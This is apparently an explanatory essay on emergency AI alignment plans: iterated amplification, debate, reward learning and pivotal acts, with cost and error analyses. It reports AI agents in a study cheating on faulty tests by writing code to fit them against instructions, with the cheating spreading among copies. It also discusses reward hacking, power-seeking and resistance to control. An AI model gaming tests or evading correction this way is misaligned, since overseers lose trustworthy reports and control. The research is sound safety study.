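# Emergency alignment proposals for an unexpectedly early AGI

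## Early AGI and the three proposals

Emergency alignment proposals are plans for making very capable AI safe if it arrives before anyone has a reliable way to do so. Three have been described in enough detail to examine. Paul Christiano proposes using AI assistants to amplify careful human reasoning. Stuart Armstrong proposes quickly teaching an AI what its human judges really meant to reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose having a capable but limited AI perform one act that stops anyone from building unsafe AI. Only Armstrong wrote his plan for an emergency. The other two began as long-range programmes, and MIRI's in particular requires preparations that take years.

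### The basic terms

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human-level intelligence across different domains. A system that could do the jobs of both an accountant and a chemist properly would qualify, but a chess program does not, however well it plays. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best people at nearly everything. It may follow AGI quickly, because an AGI could also do the work of the people who build AI.

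*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines an AI system as aligned, roughly, if it acts as its users or designers intend. An AI assistant that is told to clear a full inbox and deletes every message has followed the instruction literally, but not as the user intended. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this, because a system could understand that its owner wanted to keep the mail and still pursue an empty inbox if it was built to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that a machine with any definite goal will also behave as if it had intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, since it can achieve nothing when it is off. This leads to the fear that a badly designed AGI would resist control and seek power, perhaps to the point of causing human extinction.

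Reward is one of the main tools for shaping what an AI does. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Armstrong's example, an AI has to move a strawberry safely onto a plate while a person watches and presses a button to reward good work. After enough rounds, the AI should get good at the task.

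The AI gets its reward when a person presses the button, which depends on that person's opinion. An AI able to take control of the button or the opinion could collect the reward without moving the strawberry. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A later commenter on Armstrong's post called the worry invalid because trained systems do not aim at reward. That is a fair objection to the assumption that an AI must come to want its reward, but training still strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and sometimes that behaviour is cheating.

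### Six months' warning

Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, opened *Emergency learning* (2017) by asking what he would do if people knew superintelligent AI would arrive within six months. He would first spend a month clarifying old ideas, and would try to get his scheme working only if that month produced nothing new. His willingness to spend a sixth of the remaining time looking for something better suggests that he did not rate his options highly.

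Having decades would, first of all, let people choose what kind of AI to build. MIRI (2017), in a strategy statement attached to a fundraising appeal, doubted that most approaches to AGI could be aligned after the fact without years of delay. It wanted leading developers to steer early towards designs they could understand and account for, part by part. With six months left, developers would have to work with whatever design the industry had already built.

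One commenter who replied to Armstrong thought that a six-month deadline makes more risk acceptable and makes abstract research less useful, unless it can yield a working algorithm in time. The same commenter would have trained an AI to imitate human researchers and then had it write years' worth of alignment papers in a fraction of the time, which is similar to Christiano's idea.

The deadline mostly takes away the chance to find out what works. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 essay on why he expects alignment to fail, Yudkowsky argues that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, six months would probably be enough to build an aligned superintelligence. The knowledge in that textbook would come from a century of trial and error.

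However, some people favor moving fast because, as *Against racing to AGI* reports, they think progress in alignment comes mostly from progress in frontier AI. If so, slowing AI down would also slow alignment research, and many of those extra decades would be worth little. The last six months before AGI might then be worth more than any earlier six, because researchers would have nearly general systems to study and to help them. How much those systems would help depends on whether they can be trusted with the work.

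The source of the urgency matters as well. Another of Armstrong's commenters distinguished a deadline caused by the key research ideas having spread everywhere from one caused by a company finally owning enough data centres. In the first case almost anyone might build an AGI, while in the second there may be only a few organisations to persuade or restrain.

### The proposals and where they came from

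Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, starts from the fact that a person with helpers can do better than a person alone. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to AI assistants and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new model to produce quickly what the whole group produced slowly, and that model serves as the assistant in the next round. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by searching ahead from its network's first guesses and training the network on the results. In Christiano's version, a person's decisions about what to delegate replace the search. Christiano and Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI, now head of Anthropic) wanted to use this method for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. "Amplifying human reasoning"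 here means reasoning with AI assistance, not biologically enhancing people's intelligence, which *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, treats as a separate route to safety.

Armstrong's emergency learning keeps the person with the button but changes what the AI learns from the button. The AI studies examples of rewards that were deserved, rewards that were doubtful (the judge was drunk, or in a hurry to go home) and rewards that somebody obtained by trickery or threats. From these it has to work out what the reward should have been, and pursue that. Armstrong thought it "not certain to work by any means". He trusted it more to stop an AI from doing something extreme or manipulative than to guide one in unusual situations, because people can give many examples of not taking over the world but have very little idea what running it well would mean.

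Christiano's and Armstrong's proposals overlap somewhat. Both are close to reward modelling, a family of methods in which a learned program supplies the reward under human oversight. In one variant, recursive reward modelling, the AI also helps its human instructor define the goals and judge the behaviour. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* classes this variant as a form of iterated amplification.

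Yudkowsky and MIRI focused more on what to do with an AI than on how to train it. A pivotal act is, roughly, an action large enough to secure a good outcome or greatly improve the odds of one. MIRI imagined a project that would use AGI to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, then use the resulting technology to end the period of acute danger. It thought the AI should have only the capabilities the job required, because it expected each addition to make alignment harder. In one candidate pivotal act described on Arbital, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them ten thousand times faster than real time, which would give them about eight centuries to work on alignment in one calendar month.

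The proposals have separate authors, and other people have drawn up quite different lists. *Plan B in AI Safety approach* starts from a similar premise, that nobody will solve superintelligence alignment in time, and recommends limiting what AI can do through artificial stupidity, several layers of confinement, and an "AI nanny" backed by global surveillance. More recent plans for short timelines, such as the one in *What's the short timeline plan?*, are closer to current engineering and emphasize keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable.

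### Two separate jobs

An emergency plan has to produce an AI that does not cause a catastrophe, and it has to ensure that nobody else's AI causes one soon afterwards. The second requirement is easy to forget. Building a perfectly obedient AGI does not by itself stop a competitor from switching on a carelessly built one three months later.

MIRI's outline treats building an aligned AGI and using it to end the acute risk as separate steps. After the second step, people would have a stable period to think about the long-run future without time pressure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for the AI itself. He would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the usual outcome is that everyone dies.

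In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers what could happen if a plan succeeded only in aligning its own system. Solving alignment would probably give people AGI that follows orders. If nobody then performs a pivotal act, AGI spreads, each holder's system becomes able to improve itself, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd does not think this is inevitable. Theft could make it happen sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if American companies soon train an AI able to replace their best researchers, China could probably steal the method for making it, and perhaps the finished model.

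Armstrong's scheme deals only with the developer's own AI. If it worked perfectly, every other laboratory would still be where it was.

Christiano's proposal also deals with the developer's own AI, and it addresses everyone else's indirectly. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the aim as building AGI assistants, at any level of power, that can compete with unaligned ones and only try to help their operators. If the safe product costs no more and works as well, there is less reason to build the unsafe one. But people could still build it, so the proposal does little about anyone who is reckless or doesn't believe in the danger. It also relies on the safe version spreading before the unsafe one does damage, and in an emergency there may not be time.

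A pivotal act is aimed directly at other people's AI. It also assumes an AI that can do the job without causing a disaster of its own, which is what Armstrong and Christiano are trying to supply. The three proposals are not exactly rivals, since anyone following MIRI would still need a way to train the system and might use amplification or emergency learning. MIRI would probably not have been satisfied with either. In 2017 it wanted developers who could give a reasonable account of what all the advanced computation in their system was for, working in a project far enough ahead of its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. It did not believe that any existing project met these conditions, and six months is very little time to create one that does.

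### How soon this might matter

Armstrong's six months was a supposition. By November 2026 some forecasters were giving serious odds to something not much longer.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters on Lifland and colleagues' team now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are a sharp change from August, when even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, put no more than even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo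 and Halstead, 2026) reported that month that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

A report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

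The forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, the same arithmetic gives an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2. But the forecast also rests on other evidence. Extrapolating Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research and development that AI has automated gives late 2027. Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028, though staff may overstate those gains.

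Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They disagree about a feedback loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computing power to do AI research, which produces still better AI. Erdil doesn't think the evidence shows that this loop would run for many orders of magnitude before it stalls. His median date for full automation is 2040, but that is a different milestone from replacing AI researchers, so comparing 2040 with 2027 overstates their disagreement. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough to demand a plan that makes sense.

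Christiano falls between them, with an even shorter time horizon. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

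Armstrong's scenario is easier than any of these in one respect, because everybody in it knows when AGI will arrive. A real team would have to decide for itself that the six months had begun, and commit to a crude plan while well-informed colleagues still expected AGI in 2040.

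## How to amplify human reasoning with AI

A team that decided its six months had begun and chose Christiano's method would try to find out what a careful person would conclude with far more time and help. Christiano has a fairly exact idea of what that extra time and help means, and the training method is meant to approximate it.

### HCH, the ideal version

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precise definition anyone had of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

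Each copy has limited time, say ten minutes, and follows the same procedure:

1. Read the question, and answer it if ten minutes is enough.
2. Otherwise, write down some smaller questions whose answers would help, and send each one to a fresh copy.
3. Combine the answers that come back and pass the result up.

One reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how this ever ends. If every Hugh passes the question on unchanged, it never ends and no work gets done. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that it ends if the questions keep getting smaller. A Hugh who can't prove a theorem might see that three lemmas would let him prove it, and ask for those. He can also note how many times the question has already been split, and a copy that gets stuck can say so. This is wasteful, because copies in different branches don't talk to each other and may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

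If the questions don't get smaller at each step, HCH has no single answer. For example, a message that persuades everyone who reads it to pass it on would also fit the definition. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out solutions like that.

Kennaway also suspected that the tree would only give Hugh the answer he would have reached alone, but faster. That would be very useful in an emergency, but it isn't clear that the tree could do even that. A reader called cousin_it asked what Christiano would expect from a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day and ten queries. That is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass each other pointers to material, and added that most people aren't so optimistic. cousin_it answered that one day isn't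 enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether a tree can understand something that no single person in it has time to understand, and neither had evidence.

### The training loop

Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification is a loop of delegating and retraining that uses copies of a model, because a person can't be copied. If H is the person and Mₙ is the model after n rounds, the amplified system Amplify(H, Mₙ) is H working with several copies of Mₙ. Engineers then distill this system by training the next model on its answers, so Mₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Mₙ)). Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that if the distillation works by imitation, the loop approaches HCH, because a model that perfectly imitated a person consulting that same model would be HCH. Reaching HCH would take infinite data, an infinitely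 large model and infinite training time.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a practical version in which four processes run at once. The expert answers some questions with the main model's help, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer. A second model learns from these records to predict how the expert splits questions and combines answers. The second model works with the main model to produce many more answers than the expert has time for. The main model trains on those answers. The expert has to stay involved throughout training, because the main model's subanswers keep changing and the second model has to learn how the expert would respond to the new ones.

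At first the main model answers at random, so it can't help the expert, who can handle only easy questions. Once the model has learned to handle those, the expert can use it for slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too.

Their main example is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Engineers could train a model to imitate experts' verdicts, but the experts may be wrong. They could also train it on how real transit systems turned out, but each result takes ten years to arrive. With amplification, a person asks the model's copies which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Somebody then has to decide how much a cheaper system is worth to people who will wait longer for a bus. That is a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues want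 the model to learn such judgements from how people combine answers, while it learns to be competent. The person's decisions are the only thing that defines a good answer here, whereas in AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go determine who won.

### Why the result might be safe

The argument for safety is an induction. It starts from a first model that is aligned, perhaps because it only imitates a careful person answering simple questions. It then needs two conditions:

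- **Amplification preserves alignment.** If the model is aligned, so is the system made of a person and several copies of that model.
- **Distillation preserves alignment.** If the amplified system is aligned, so is the model trained to reproduce its answers.

If both hold in every round, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. After a single failure of either, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect later models to be aligned.

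Amplification can fail even when every copy is trying to help. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the example of splitting "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" This sensible-looking split produces an action optimised for a rough model of the user's values, which may be wrong. Distillation can also fail, because a model might match the amplified system on the training questions but behave differently on others. A reader of Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the scheme.

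The model also has to improve. If amplification adds an amount *a* of ability and distillation loses an amount *d*, a round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*, as Chi Nguyen (2020) explains in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*. This is a fairly low bar, since ten copies that together do 10% better than one still give the next model something to learn. Copies are also easier to manage than employees because they can work one after another and have no office politics.

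Alignment seems to leave less room for error, because small losses could add up over many rounds. Christiano hopes that they would shrink instead. Nguyen reports Christiano's view that a partly corrigible system, meaning one that mostly leaves people able to correct it, would become more corrigible as it scaled up. The induction could then tolerate much larger losses, but nobody has proved that such systems would behave this way.

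### What one tree costs

Suppose that every question splits into five subquestions and that there are six levels below the original question. The number of consultations is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531.

At ten minutes each, this comes to about 3,255 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need 81 weeks, three times the length of the emergency. A hundred people could finish in about four working days. With 15,625 people, enough to staff the whole bottom level at once, it could take as little as 70 minutes, because each of the seven levels takes ten. But that is a lot of skilled people to ask for, and all of them would be needed again for the next question.

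Distillation starts with the simplest kind of question. People answer these questions unaided, and a model learns to do the same. People then answer questions one level up, using five calls to that model for each, and a second model learns from their answers. After six rounds, a single call to the latest model replaces the whole tree. A person who wants to stay involved can split the original question themselves, have the previous model answer the five parts, and finish in ten minutes.

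Humans now spend their time producing training examples. If each of the seven models needed 1,000 examples, that would be 7,000 consultations, or about 1,170 hours, roughly a third of the time one tree takes. Later questions would need almost no human time. The saving grows with depth. A seventh level below the root would add 78,125 consultations and bring the human tree to about 16,300 hours, while distillation would need one more round.

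The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption. In their experiments on small algorithmic puzzles, Christiano and colleagues needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to a hand-written program that split the questions. A person taking ten minutes per call would need 1,000 to 4,000 hours to do the same, and the researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more calls. However, teaching a model to split the puzzles still took far fewer examples than teaching it directly from correct answers, which took tens of millions.

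Distillation also discards the tree. The final model may reach its answer in a completely different way, and it produces no subanswers to check.

### Imitation or reward

Engineers can train a new model to predict what the amplified system would write, or they can have the amplified system score the new model's own answers and train the model to get high scores.

Training by imitation keeps the model close to what a person with helpers might do, while training on reward lets it find answers that nobody in the system would have thought of. Some of these answers will be better, but others will only look better, which is another case of reward hacking. In 2016, Christiano guessed that a system trained on reward could probably be as capable as its learning algorithm allowed, while one trained on imitation probably couldn't.

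In comments that Nguyen included in her guide, he says he later came to prefer distilling with reward, training the model to maximise the approval of an overseer made up of a person and AI helpers. He adds that an unaided person couldn't understand what the AI was doing at all. A model that is weaker than its overseer also loses little by seeking approval, because it can rely on the overseer to judge long-term effects.

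But a score has to come from somewhere. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use reward to train a model that hands parts of its task to copies of itself. Each copy's reward is

R = s + λ × (the average success of the subtasks it handed out),

where s is its success at its own task and λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. With λ = 0.4, a copy that succeeds, and sees three of its four subtasks succeed, gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Using the success rate instead of the number of successes means that a copy can't raise its score just by handing out more work. In a crafting game, a program could check whether each subtask had succeeded. For questions about long documents there was no such program, so Gandhi and colleagues had another language model act as judge. A team asking about transit policy, or about alignment, would also depend on a judge,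 and its training signal would be no better than the judge was.

Hubinger expects imitation to be competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for tasks like fine motor control. In an emergency, a team would mostly want written reasoning. Imitation gives up less ability on that kind of work and avoids some of the risk, so it looks like the better first choice.

### Narrow or broad messages

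A team must also decide how much each person in the system may see. With broad messages, which Saunders calls high-bandwidth oversight, a person gets between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the question and the subanswers as time allows. With narrow messages, each person sees only inputs from a small fixed set and passes along anything longer without reading it.

People are restricted so severely because some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a form of blackmail, might corrupt whoever reads it. A corrupted copy can pass the input to others, and a bigger tree has more places where such an input can enter. If the set of possible messages is small enough, engineers might be able to verify that none of them would corrupt a reader.

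The set of possible inputs has to be very small. Christiano speculated that 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ would probably not be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. Saunders points out that you could, in principle, write down what the person does with each input and replace the person with the resulting table. At ten minutes an entry, a table of 10⁸ entries would take about 1,900 years to fill in, so a real team would need a cleverer way to check. The table is still useful as a thought experiment, because anyone who doubts that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could do good philosophy should also doubt that people exchanging such narrow messages could.

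Narrow messages also lose what people know but can't explain. For example, a translator who sees a whole sentence does better than a group who each see two words. To use narrow messages, the team would first have to work out explicit rules for reasoning about values and decisions, which could take longer than it has. With broad messages, it can leave much of this to people's good sense.

Saunders thinks Christiano's claims about scaling to very capable systems depend on the narrow version. He suggests that the broad version could serve as a fallback for limited tasks and a limited period if nothing better is ready in time. The broad version is therefore the realistic choice for an emergency, though the team would be using a version that its inventor trusts less, and would need to know when to stop using it.

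### Debate in place of a tree

Most of the 19,531 consultations in the example tree would confirm things that nobody disputes. Debate tries to send human attention only to the points in dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the procedure:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
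4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model said the most true and useful things.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In their example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every destination's merits, because each debater has an incentive to raise the strongest objection to the other's case.

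A debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. In the example tree, each path passes through seven questions, so a judge who spent ten minutes on each would finish in 70 minutes. The same method works for disputes about large totals. If the debaters disagree about how many of the first million numbers are prime, the challenger says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number that anybody can check.

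Amplification relies on a person, or a stand-in for one, to think of the right subquestions. Debate has an opponent as capable as the speaker look for the weak point, so it could still work where no human would know what to ask. Debate can also be shallower. To find the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing them in pairs, an amplification tree needs about ten levels. A debate needs only two statements, since anyone who names a poor destination loses to an opponent who names a better one. In theory, the methods are about equally powerful. With perfect recursion in amplification and perfect play in debate, both can solve the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

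Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The original proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so it leaves out cases where an honest debater can't complete the calculation that would expose a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) covers protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its running time is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a successful protocol as one in which the first debater answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium of the game, but real training may not reach an equilibrium.

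Once training is over, the model can give its answer without the debate. A team could also combine the methods by keeping the tree and training a model to write the subquestions most likely to expose a bad answer, as Irving and colleagues suggest. For a team with few people and little time, this seems better than having the staff think of every subquestion.

### Imitating one particular person

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, proposes to skip the splitting and imitate a whole person. The starting point is that a scanned and emulated brain would probably care at least a little about the person it came from. Wyeth has never seen another convincing plan for aligning something smarter than its user. Since nobody can scan a brain well enough yet, the plan is to learn the person from the outside:

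1. Record what a volunteer does, together with detailed measurements of brain and body.
2. Train a new network to predict each action from the situation and the measurements.
3. Supply older and older measurements as training goes on. With fresh ones, the network could just detect a decision that the volunteer had already made. With older ones, it has to work out what the volunteer will decide.
4. Run the finished imitation, as fast as the available computers allow.

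At 100 times human speed, the imitation would do 50 years of thinking in six months, and nobody would have to cut the work into ten-minute pieces. Even a short run might help. Wyeth suggests running the imitation 20 seconds ahead of the person it imitates, to warn them of a line of reasoning they are about to regret.

Wyeth pleads with readers to train a new network rather than adapt a huge existing model, because a network that starts from scratch is unlikely to begin much smarter than the volunteer, which limits the damage if the imitation goes wrong. Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is ensuring that the network has to predict only the volunteer. If the volunteer is chatting with a colleague, predicting the next ten minutes means predicting the colleague too. To avoid this, the training environment would have to supply everything that comes from outside the volunteer.

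Readers raised other problems. Some people would be dangerous with this much power, even if the copy were faithful. A copy that runs much faster than its original may also drift away from the original's values. And a competitor could win by building minds without human limits. Wyeth would choose the first people carefully and copy more than ten of them so that they could restrain each other. Wyeth also admits that the method almost certainly scales worse than the usual way of building AI.

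In an emergency, the shortage of data looks like a worse problem than any of these. Somebody who talked nonstop for 16 hours a day would produce about 26 million words in six months, while developers train large language models on trillions. The brain measurements are supposed to make up the difference, but nobody knows whether they would. The recording would have to begin years before an emergency for this plan to be useful in one.

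### What has to exist beforehand

The other versions also need preparation, above all a model that faithfully imitates careful reasoning. Christiano and colleagues started with a network that answered at random, so it posed little danger at first. A team with six months would have to start with its best existing model, which would be far more competent. But the induction requires the first model to be aligned, and the team might be unable to show that it was. Training a replacement from scratch would probably take too long and produce too weak a model. Someone would therefore have to build the starting model before the emergency, with this use in mind.

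It would also need people who are good at splitting questions. Hubinger observes that the method only has to work for the people who supply the training data, so a laboratory could select and train them in advance. The method might not need many examples. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) taught a small model to call itself on pieces of a problem by training it on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger one, and its scores on four tests rose by a median of 28%. Writing 1,000 such examples would take people 250 hours at 15 minutes each, or 8,000 hours at a working day each. But the small model only had to learn a technique, and people's judgement about values may take many more examples to convey.

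The questions must be divisible into subquestions. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive solution in which each call needs exponentially less context than a single unbroken chain of reasoning would. This rules out the objection that some computable problems are indivisible in principle. But the recursion may have to be exponentially deep and may repeat the same calls many times, so it may take too much computation to be practical. The proof also doesn't help anyone find a split that a person could follow, and "Is this plan for aligning AI any good?" isn't yet a well-defined computation. A team would want a collection of worked examples from the field it cares about, including both main questions and subquestions, since the model has to learn to answer both.

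Finally, the team would need to reserve computing power in advance. In the 2018 experiments, amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. Christiano says the rounds should run alongside normal training and take no longer than it does, so the team would need at least enough computers for a full training run of its best model.

Running a tree of models is now cheap. On a test that involves comparing many pairs of entries, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 58 to 76 by letting it call itself three levels deep instead of one, and the average cost rose from 33 to 39 cents. On questions about computer code, however, the score fell from 62 to 58 with the extra depth. At one cent a call, all 19,531 consultations in the example tree would cost about $195. A hurried team might therefore do the first distillation, run the tree with models in place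 of people, and put off the later rounds. The team would pay more for each answer but keep a record of every subquestion and subanswer for people to read.

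## How to tell whether amplified reasoning can be trusted

A record of every subanswer helps only if somebody can check it. Reading all 19,531 answers in the example tree would take about 325 hours at a minute each, so a team with six months could do this for only a few questions and needs quicker tests. Most of these tests involve running the tree on problems with known answers, or planting a mistake and watching what happens to it.

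### Errors that add up

Suppose that the final answer is right only if every step is right, and that each step goes wrong one time in a thousand. The chance that the whole tree succeeds is

0.999^19,531 ≈ 0.000000003,

or about three in a billion.

The obvious remedy is to put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. A step now fails only if at least two copies get it wrong, which happens about 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003 of the time. The chance of success becomes

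0.999997^19,531 ≈ 0.94.

This triples the bill to about $586, which is a very good price for going from almost no chance to 94%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to a much longer task. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time failed beyond five or six disks when asked for the whole solution at once. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small, cheap model, which saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated the call for each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other.

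If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, voting fails about once in a billion steps. The system made all one million moves correctly. The lead it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

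Voting does harm when each copy is wrong more often than right. By the same formula, if a copy is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. This problem didn't arise in the puzzle because the researchers supplied a working strategy and each position has one correct next move. A team asking whether an alignment plan is good wouldn't know whether its copies were right more than half the time, and two good answers might not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues leave such questions to future work, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models also voted on how to split the problem.

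Defenders of amplification can fairly reply that most questions don't need every step to be right. Someone given three cost estimates for a tunnel can notice that one is absurd. The all-or-nothing calculation fits a proof, where one false lemma invalidates the whole argument, better than it fits the transit example.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. To test it, Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had expected some trouble of this kind, so they discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (roughly 550 words). Such answers tended to come from confused reasoning, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes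 were both wrong.

If all three copies share just one error in ten, the example tree's chance of success falls from 94% to about 14%, and adding more copies of the same model hardly helps. The team could easily miss this, because shared mistakes would occur on average once in 10,000 steps, and a test on 10,000 steps would have a 37% chance of finding none. Rewording the question for each copy, or using models from different developers, might make the errors less alike.

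### Copies that imitate each other

Copies can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, meaning models that can take actions such as running code. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program fails. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting a correct program and failing or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected.

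In most of the experiments, the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. Three votes from agents that have read each other's answers are therefore little more evidence than one vote.

A checker that rejects bad answers doesn't fully solve this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected work stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the rejected work would stop the spread. Warnings worked well if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if nobody had judged the cheat, and 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

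Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six others, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Christiano's tree has some protection against this, because copies in different branches start afresh and don't see each other's work. Vaid's results suggest that starting afresh helps. Among agents that went on to a new problem, 70% cheated if they had already seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But keeping the copies apart wastes work, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to let them share.

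The choice of model may matter more than the arrangement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the system had accepted. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Caution is also warranted because every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest work always failed, which gave the agents an unusually strong reason to copy whatever passed. A team should run the experiment on its own model and its own kind of question, by planting a wrong answer and counting how many copies of the model repeat it. Reading the models' written reasoning is no substitute, because that reasoning can leave out the real causes of behaviour and is becoming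 a less complete record of models' thinking.

### Questions that won't split

Voting and separation can't help if nobody can divide the question into parts that make sense on their own. The nonprofit Ought (2020) tested whether people could do this. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

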